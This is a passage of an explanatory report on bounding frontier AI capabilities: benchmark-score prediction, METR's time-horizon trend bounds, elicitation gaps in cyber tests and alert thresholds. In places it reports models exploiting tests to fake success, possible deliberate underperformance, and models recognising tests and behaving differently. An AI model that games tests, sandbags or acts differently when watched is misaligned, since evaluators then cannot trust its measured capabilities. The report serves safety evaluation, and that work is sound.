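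"Rank 2" refers to the two products in the correction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two because hidden scores were easiest to recover with that number, even when they removed the newest 17 models from the data used to learn the pattern. Two components also explained more than 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. That evidence is weaker because those parts were small. The one with 13 benchmarks contained only six models.

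### How large the errors are

The table gives the median absolute error in score points, meaning that half of the errors were smaller and half were larger.

| Test of BenchPress | Known scores for each model | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden scores, May 2026 data | Half of its scores | 4.6 |
| Hidden scores, August 2026 data | Half of its scores | 4.4 |
| Rest of the scorecard, best five benchmarks | Up to 5 | 3.93 |
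| Rest of the scorecard, five cheap benchmarks | Up to 5 | 4.55 |
| 27 newly released models | 1 | 9.20 |
| 27 newly released models | 5 | 4.83 |
| 27 newly released models | 10 | 2.57 |

On the May data, BenchPress's median error was less than half the error from guessing each benchmark's average for every model, which was about 10 points. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because running the same model again can change its score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. BenchPress's error was slightly lower on the August data, even though only 15% of the cells were filled. That dataset was larger but sparser, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

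The best five benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) and the Codeforces programming rating. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these five because they gave the lowest error on the same table, and they caution that the error of 3.93 does not show how well the set would work on future models. The test on 27 new models, all released in 2025, is closer to a real release decision because, for each model, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier.

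The errors are still too low for models with few scores in the table, because the calculation counts every score BenchPress was given as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores. When BenchPress received ten of them, ten of the 21 errors were zero by definition, and the model's median error was 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so the ten zeros had much less effect, and its median error was 5.7 points. For the nine models with more than 40 scores, the median of their errors with ten scores known was 4.2 points, compared with 2.57 for all 27 models.

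Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. They gave it the model's known scores and five similar models as examples. When they included the names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.50 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. Without the names, its error rose to 4.70, about the same as BenchPress's. The names let GPT-5.5 use information from its training about well-known models, but this would be little help with a model nobody has written about yet.

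Smola's independent test was less encouraging. It used a simpler linear predictor on an earlier version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. With five benchmarks chosen to explain as much variation as possible, the correlations in the data implied an R² of 0.756, but the actual R² on models left out of the fit was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing the average. Choosing benchmarks at random did no worse. On the complete MMLU table, however, the expected and actual R² were both about 0.92.

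Smola blames gaps in the BenchPress data, which leave too few models with scores on the same benchmarks to show reliably which benchmarks predict which. The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because R² squares the errors, so a few large misses can lower it sharply while barely changing the median error. An evaluator should check predictions on models left out of the fit, because a method can fit a sparse table well and still predict poorly for other models.

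BenchPress is better at ranking models than at predicting their exact scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. This could help a developer judge whether a new model is likely to beat one that has been fully evaluated.

### Why the median error is the wrong figure for safety

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few large misses would dominate an average. Those misses matter most for a release decision, since any of them could be a missed hazard. The median error could be 4.6 points whether the worst errors were 10 points or 50.

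Helm and colleagues used an established form of matrix completion to predict scores on whole benchmarks that a model had not taken. The average error was 10.5 points on the HELM tasks and 9.6 on tasks from Every Eval Ever, another public collection. Their best method, which also compares the text of models' answers, reduced the average errors to 10.0 and 6.9 points. Their data differ from BenchPress's, so these figures do not show how much of the gap between the two studies' errors comes from using an average.

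The median absolute error also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, although only underestimates are unsafe. Matrix completion may be prone to underestimates when a model is unusual, because the penalty on large corrections pulls predictions towards the model's general level. A model with one exceptional skill will therefore tend to get too low a prediction for that skill, unless its known scores already reveal the strength.

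### When to distrust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect prediction error, and eight had a clear effect on both of their error measures. Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few known results, or no closely correlated benchmark in the table. They were worse for models that scored low overall, were not reasoning models, had few known scores, or resembled no other model. They were also worse when the earlier models in the data were old. Removing other benchmarks on the same topic, or other models from the same company, had no clear effect.

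A new frontier model has some of these advantages, since it is usually a strong reasoning model. But if it is the first to reach some level of skill, the table may contain no closely similar model. A new test of a dangerous skill will also have few known results.

BenchPress uses a small neural network to estimate how far off each prediction is likely to be, based on the influences above and on how much different prediction methods disagree. For the 20% of predictions that the network rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. A developer could accept those predictions for now and spend the available days running the tests whose predictions are least reliable.

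### From a predicted score to an upper bound

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the same error estimates to put an interval around each prediction. Their method, conformal prediction, sets the interval's width from the errors of earlier predictions. For each earlier prediction, they divide the actual error by the network's estimate of that error. They then multiply the 90th percentile of these ratios by the new prediction's estimated error to get the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval.

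The 90% interval was 27 points wide, or 13.5 points on either side of the prediction. That is about three times the median error. The 95% interval was 35 points wide.

A release decision needs only the upper end, and a developer can calculate that directly. Suppose a company has 39 earlier predictions for which it later measured the true score. For each one it calculates

(true score − predicted score) / estimated error.

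The ratio is positive when the prediction was too low. The company sorts the 39 ratios, and the second largest is 2.6. If the new case is like the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of the 40 positions below, between and above them. Two of those positions are above 2.6, so the chance that the new ratio exceeds 2.6 is 2 in 40, or 5%.

The new model has a predicted score of 48 and an estimated error of 5 points. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is

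48 + 2.6 × 5 = 61.

If the capability threshold is 60, the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Adding the median error of 4.6 to the prediction would have given 52.6, which looks safely below the threshold.

With only 18 earlier predictions, the company could not get a 95% bound this way, because the new ratio would have a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of exceeding even the largest of the 18 earlier ratios. BenchPress accepts benchmarks with as few as eight scores, so it pools errors from all benchmarks to set its intervals. Its stated 90% coverage is therefore an average over benchmarks, and coverage on any one of them could be lower. The calculation also assumes that the new model is like the earlier ones, which may be false for a new kind of model.

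### Few of the tests measure dangerous skills

Most of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress table cover mathematics, programming, tool use, general knowledge and similar abilities. The table has no category for biological or chemical weapons. CyberGym, which tests work with software vulnerabilities, is one of the few entries close to a dangerous capability. The table also includes safety tests from the OLMES suite, but these measure how a model behaves, which is a separate part of hazard from capability.

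The OLMES safety tests were also the hardest to match with another benchmark. Their strongest correlation with any other benchmark was 0.62, compared with 0.97 for the median benchmark. The 0.97 is inflated, because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, nearly all of them strong. But a correlation of 0.62 still leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will refuse a harmful request.

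Benchmarks chosen for general ability may also fail to cover dangerous skills. Smola left a group of benchmarks out of the selection process, then tried to predict results on that group from the selected benchmarks. The predictions were no better than those from randomly selected benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to predict results on a biology or cyber test therefore has to include that test when deciding which quick benchmarks to run.

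A company could do this with its own records, because BenchPress accepts tables supplied by users. If it has privately tested how much earlier models help with biological weapons, it can add those results as a new column. The prediction's usefulness depends on how many models have taken the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked this on 23 well-covered benchmarks by hiding most of the scores in one column at a time. The median 80% interval was 23 points wide with 20 known scores in the column and 32 points wide with five. With five scores, a prediction of 45 would therefore mean a range from 29 to 61, and a company with a threshold of 60 would have to run the test.

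## Upper bounds from the trend in capability

An evaluator can also use a model's release date to set an upper bound on its capability. AI capability has grown at a fairly regular pace for years, so the evaluator can project from a company's models last year how capable its next ones are likely to be, then add an allowance for error. This can be done before a new model exists, which leaves only a check that the model fits the trend once it arrives.

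METR set such a bound for OpenAI in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Enough time has passed to compare the bound with later models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI capability in human terms. METR keeps a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with clear criteria for success. METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates. The AI model being evaluated then attempts each task several times.

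METR fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

σ is the logistic function again, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The fit picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and it gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, it is

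h × (1/4)^(1/β).

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.82. On that curve, the model would have a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task, so a model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its time horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

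The human task times are imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The extra ability needed to multiply the horizon by a given factor also varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore took much less extra ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

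### The bound METR set in November 2025

METR considered two threat scenarios, a tenfold speedup of AI research and an AI outside human control. It wanted to know whether OpenAI might build a system capable enough for either one within six months. METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 had covered later models only if their improvement over GPT-5 was no larger than GPT-5's improvement over o3. That condition was circular, because someone had to measure a new model to learn whether the assessment covered it. METR now preferred to set the limit in calendar time.

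It began by checking that the new model was on trend. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The new figure fell between the predictions of two trends that Kwa and colleagues had described, one in which horizons double every seven months and a more recent one in which they double every four. This comparison is more reliable than the wide interval around each horizon suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and a different choice would tend to move both horizons in the same direction.

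METR then looked for reasons why the measurement might be too low:

- **Faulty tasks.** Some of the failures came from ambiguous or broken tasks. Removing seven of these raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. It raised GPT-5's by the same 28%, so the new model still looked on trend.
- **Cheating.** METR had marked 14 successful-looking attempts as failures because the model had exploited the test. Counting them as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes. With the faulty tasks removed as well, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.
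- **Tools and token budget.** OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget yet, but the model gained little after the first 5 million.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** METR found no sign of it in 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning. It called its evidence weak, because the model could probably recognise METR's tests and might leave no trace.

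None of these checks changed METR's conclusion, and because the result was on trend, METR could extrapolate. It used a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates having drawn a different set of tasks and attempts. The method draws task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Each draw gives slightly different horizons for OpenAI's past models, and so a different growth rate and a different starting point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR projected the trend from each draw forward and took the 97.5th percentile at each future date.

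With the 60-day head start METR allowed for internal use, the worst case by April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, below METR's ceiling of 20 hours.

A hand calculation comes close to this result. If h₀ is the starting horizon, T the number of months ahead, L the head start and D the doubling time, the projected horizon is

h₀ × 2^((T + L)/D).

From mid-November to mid-April is five months, and the head start adds two.

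| Doubling time | From the point estimate, 2 h 42 min | From the top of the interval, 5 h 50 min |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 h 24 min | 11 h 40 min |
| 4 months | 9 h 5 min | 19 h 37 min |

The central case is between five and nine hours. METR's worst case is higher because it allows for the measurement being too low and for fast growth. That worst case is still well below the last figure in the table, which assumes both at once, though they are unlikely to occur together in any single draw. The 20-hour ceiling happens to cover even that combination. The head start raises the projection by 22% with the slow doubling time and 41% with the fast one.

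### What the low-risk finding depended on

An outsider can repeat this arithmetic but not check all of its assumptions. METR relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not independently verify:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from effective compute.
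- The company knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling. METR had chosen the 60-day head start before it received any of this, and concluded afterwards that the ceiling was justified. Readers cannot check that conclusion for themselves because the information is confidential.

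METR also had to argue that a 20-hour horizon would be harmless. It reasoned that speeding up researchers tenfold would take nearly full automation of their engineering work, because in some areas reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents that followed the trend would be too unreliable for that. METR expected their 80% horizon to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, so they would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. It added that models do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

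The argument therefore depends on reliability. If a model reached the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes and β stayed at 0.82, it would complete 42% of 20-hour tasks. Someone who can run many attempts and recognise a good result might find that rate useful, but it would be a poor basis for letting the model do research unsupervised.

### The bound against later measurements

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which complicates the comparison. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, recent growth looked faster.

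| Period used for the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with old figures for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The November bound has no exact equivalent on the new scale, but it would be between 12 and 21 hours if the change of suite raised it by 11% to 55% and the correction lowered it by up to 20%.

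Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was therefore around six hours, which is within the range of the hand calculation. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its results in February, and Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon a month later, so GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon was also below 12 hours.

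GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer comparison. METR published its pre-release assessment of the model on 26 June 2026. Subtracting a 60-day head start gives late April, the date of the bound. METR's standard estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, which is below the bound even without any conversion, but the model's cheating made the estimate very uncertain. The measurements of OpenAI's models therefore give no clear sign that the bound failed, but they can't establish that it held.

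Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This does not contradict METR's bound, which covered only OpenAI. But an evaluator who had applied the original bound of 13 hours 25 minutes to the whole industry would have seen a central estimate above it before April.

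The choice of past data seems to have mattered more than the choice of percentile. METR's growth rates came from several years of OpenAI models. If METR had started from the same 2 hours 42 minutes but used the 89-day doubling time later found on the new suite, its central projection after seven months would have been about 14 hours, which is above the 97.5th percentile it published. A bootstrap accounts for random variation in tasks and attempts, but it cannot correct for a growth rate that has since changed.

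There is some evidence that the rate changed. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, though with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. When METR warned about trend breaks a year earlier, it gave algorithmic breakthroughs and large increases in compute as examples.

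If OpenAI's time horizons had sped up by the same factor from a four-month doubling time, the central projection for April would have been 27 hours, above METR's ceiling. The published estimates for OpenAI show nothing that extreme, and an index of benchmark scores doesn't necessarily speed up by the same factor as a time horizon. METR also noted that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Even so, the apparent break in Anthropic's trend began around the time METR was setting its bound for OpenAI, and METR needed a year of internal data to measure it.

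### When models outgrow the tasks

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost everything in it. Cotra, who works at METR, had recently forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 and already thought that too low. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, she counted 14 that Opus 4.6 had completed at least once.

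The intervals widened as a result. The top of the interval was about five times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That upper end is far above METR's earlier ceiling of 20 hours, so the measurement could not show that Opus 4.6 was below the ceiling on the day it came out, let alone six months later. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

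The old suite's shortage of long tasks was apparent when METR set its bound. METR estimated the highest horizon the suite could measure by constructing a hypothetical model from the best result any model had achieved on each task. This hypothetical model had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR treated this as a rough guide because the method picked the luckiest result on every task after the fact. Still, the suite probably could not have distinguished a model at the 13-hour worst case from one at the 20-hour ceiling. The new suite is larger, but it has no task over 30 hours, and METR has human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

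With so few hard tasks, technical choices that once made little difference now change the result considerably. METR tried several on Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to 7 h 11 min |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 h |
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% |
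| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, possibly by nothing or by 60% |

The second change shortens the model's horizon even though it improves the model's record. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer tasks.

These changes mostly lower the 50% horizon, so METR's standard figure is probably too high for recent models, which is the safer error. The 80% horizon is probably too low, because other curves raise it by up to 100% and METR thinks errors in the human times also lower it. METR's safety argument relied on models being unreliable at long tasks, so an evaluator who reuses that argument should first raise the 80% horizon.

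### The same procedure a year later

METR has since added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended. It published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

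Models did worse when the work required judgement. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

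The November 2025 procedure would no longer support a low-risk finding. Extending Sol's 11.3 hours in June 2026 by eight months, to cover six months of growth and a two-month head start, gives a central projection of about 45 hours with a four-month doubling time and 25 hours even with the old seven-month doubling time. Both projections exceed the 20-hour ceiling before the evaluator adds any allowance for error, and both start from a measurement that METR did not consider robust.

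This does not mean that OpenAI's models had become dangerous in the ways METR feared. METR had judged 20 hours too low for its threat scenarios, and never claimed that danger begins just above it. The weak results on judgement are a reason to think the true danger level is higher, at least for automating research. The gap between benchmarks and daily work is another reason. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

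Other evidence makes it hard to just raise the ceiling. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development, though by much less than tenfold. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it judges to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. To justify a new ceiling, an evaluator would need to know how much a model with a 45-hour horizon on checkable tasks speeds up real research, which can't be worked out from the time horizon alone.

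An evaluator with only a few days may not have time to measure a new model's horizon in full, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model. The evaluator can still use the trend to check whether the model is a surprise. For risks from misaligned models, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes assessing a whole company at regular intervals as much more promising than assessing each model at its public release. In its first such project, METR could bound the risk without caveats that its earlier work had needed.

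## Allowing for capability that a short test does not bring out

Predicted scores and trend projections both start from test results, so they inherit any weakness in how evaluators ran the tests. A short test usually gives a model less time and less help than a determined user would. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do under better conditions. If evaluators know roughly how large the gap is, they can allow for it with a margin.

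### Why short tests understate capability

A team with only a few days tends to give the model one or a few attempts at each task, limit the tokens it can use, connect it to simple tools and skip fine-tuning. The team may also be testing an early checkpoint. Each of these can lower the score.

Token limits lower a model's results most on long tasks, such as a serious cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 289 software and cyber tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A low limit therefore barely affects a model's results on short tasks but rules out many of the long ones.

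### The size of the gap in cyber tests

In March 2026, AISI and the evaluation company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

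AISI later expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so the smaller budget makes a frontier model look about 13 months less advanced. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models from different dates, but acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do.

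The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. The latest models did even better with 100 million tokens or more, so 14 hours is not an upper limit. The gap is also growing, as the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months, the gap widens by about 1.5 doublings a year, and a margin measured on last year's models will be too small for this year's.

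AISI found a similar effect on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 16 steps with 100 million. The person running the model needed no special skill to get the improvement.

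Test results can change a lot between checkpoints of the same model. AISI first tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that completed all of The Last Ones, the same simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. These samples are small, and if the two checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But a company that relied on the first test would have believed that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

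Larger token budgets are not especially expensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550. The usage caps that developers place on outside testers may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Other subjects, and more attempts

The gap varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six frontier models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the token limits, let models submit many answers to each task, and calculated the effect of splitting a model's tokens among ten separate attempts. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

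| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Many answers instead of one | Ten short attempts instead of one long one, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

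Extra tokens bring only small gains in software, partly because evaluators already use large token budgets there. METR likewise found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little after its first 5 million tokens. Applying AISI's sevenfold gap to every subject would often add far too much to the estimate.

The last two columns count a task as solved if any of the answers was right. That is realistic for someone who can tell which answer works, such as an attacker who can try out an exploit, but less so where checking is slow or needs an expert. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that parallel attempts often produce a right answer that the model then fails to pick out. Newer models also gained less from splitting their tokens across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

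### The 2023 estimate for tools, prompts and fine-tuning

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) is still a common reference for the gains from tools and fine-tuning. The survey compares very different improvements by expressing each as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C and then improved performs as well as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much as training with five times the compute would have.

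Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute on tests of facts and arithmetic. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics test. Because such improvements are cheap enough for many people to make after release, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability considered dangerous.

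These figures describe older models, many of which had no tools and did not reason step by step. Developers now build both into their models, so a test of a current model already includes part of the gain. There is still room for improvement, though. Opus 4.6 did much better with an experimental scaffold.

### Working out a margin

An evaluator has to put these effects on one scale to combine them. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model's 80% cyber time horizon reaches 40 hours. Its quick test uses 2.5 million tokens per task, plain tools and an early checkpoint, and gives a horizon of 2 hours. The company measures its allowance for each effect in doublings of the horizon.

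**Tokens.** AISI's rise from 2 to 14 hours is log₂ 7, or 2.8 doublings.

The company assumes that tools and fine-tuning give a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the low end of the 2023 range. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a fivefold gain equals log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years, or 8.4 months, of progress. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is 1.8 doublings.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview raised the success rate on The Last Ones from 30% to 60%. On METR's time-horizon curve, with the slope of 0.82 implied by METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this increase requires a time horizon 4.6 times as long, or 2.2 doublings. The sample is tiny and the slope comes from other tasks, so the company allows for half of this, 1.1 doublings.

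**Attempts.** The company adds nothing, because it assumes that extra attempts would share the same 50 million tokens.

If the effects are independent, the doublings add up to 5.7. Subtracting them from the threshold means halving it 5.7 times:

40 hours / 2^5.7 ≈ 46 minutes.

The model's 2 hours is well above this, so the company flags it. But if the effects overlap completely, only the largest one counts. The adjusted threshold is then 40 / 2^2.8, or about 5 hours 45 minutes, and the model would pass.

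The evidence on whether these effects overlap is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues' gains from tokens and from repeated answers come from the same runs, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. In the 2023 survey, fine-tuning was worth 5 on a set of school mathematics problems, and adding a vote among many answers raised this only to 6. Effects can also reinforce each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger token budget added 8.3 points when models received no feedback on their answers and 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right. A cautious evaluator should therefore add the effects unless testing them together shows that they overlap, but even the sum is not a guaranteed maximum.

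The company can also replace an allowance with a measurement. Suppose it reruns the test with 50 million tokens and the model's horizon only doubles, to 4 hours. The token allowance is no longer needed, and the other two allowances total 2.9 doublings, so the adjusted threshold is about 5 hours 20 minutes. The model now passes, unless statistical error closes the remaining gap. If its horizon had risen to 14 hours, as at AISI's frontier, the company would have flagged it.

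A model may perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and no known fixed margin covers the difference. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google's new model recognises tests much more often than earlier ones did, with unclear effects on its results.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a margin by setting an alert threshold slightly before each Critical Capability Level, a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, was still the newest edition in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

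The alert threshold is mainly meant to warn Google that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's former six-month trigger had a similar purpose. Google deals with the elicitation gap separately, by trying to give models suitable scaffolding and enough computation during the tests. It acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder than its own evaluators to draw out a capability, and that the tests must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to try much harder than it does, so it also uses evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work.

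When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, usually with extra safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. It may also test more often if progress speeds up. The framework's glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels but gives no number, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is large enough.

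### How late a test may detect a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a formal model of what happens when tests give only a lower bound. They place every danger on one scale and let y be the model's true level. The estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test has detected. Tests above y always fail, and tests below it succeed only some of the time. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

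P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the estimate falls short by at least d is e^(−kd). The average shortfall, which Bova and colleagues call the bias, approaches 1/k as y rises. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests therefore halves the bias.

Their examples use a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold of 5 and models that advance by one level per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

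| Result | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 0.5 levels | 2 levels |
| Average delay in detecting the crossing | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of never detecting it | Almost none | Just under 10% |
| Chance of never detecting it if sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |

The delays cover only crossings that the tests eventually detect. The last row shows why evaluators need tests for dangers beyond the threshold. Few tests remain that a model just past the threshold could trigger, and if the harder tests are poor, later models may also go undetected.

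Evaluators need sensitive tests around models' current level to reduce the bias, and sensitive tests at and just above the threshold to reduce the delay. Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their budget between the two. If evaluators test only near the current frontier, they fall behind when progress speeds up. If they test only at the threshold, they may not see the danger rising until a model crosses it. Starting late makes both problems harder to fix, because evaluators have less time to build tests and less data on how fast the danger is growing.

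The formula also gives a margin. To keep the chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold to 5%, evaluators must set the alert lower by

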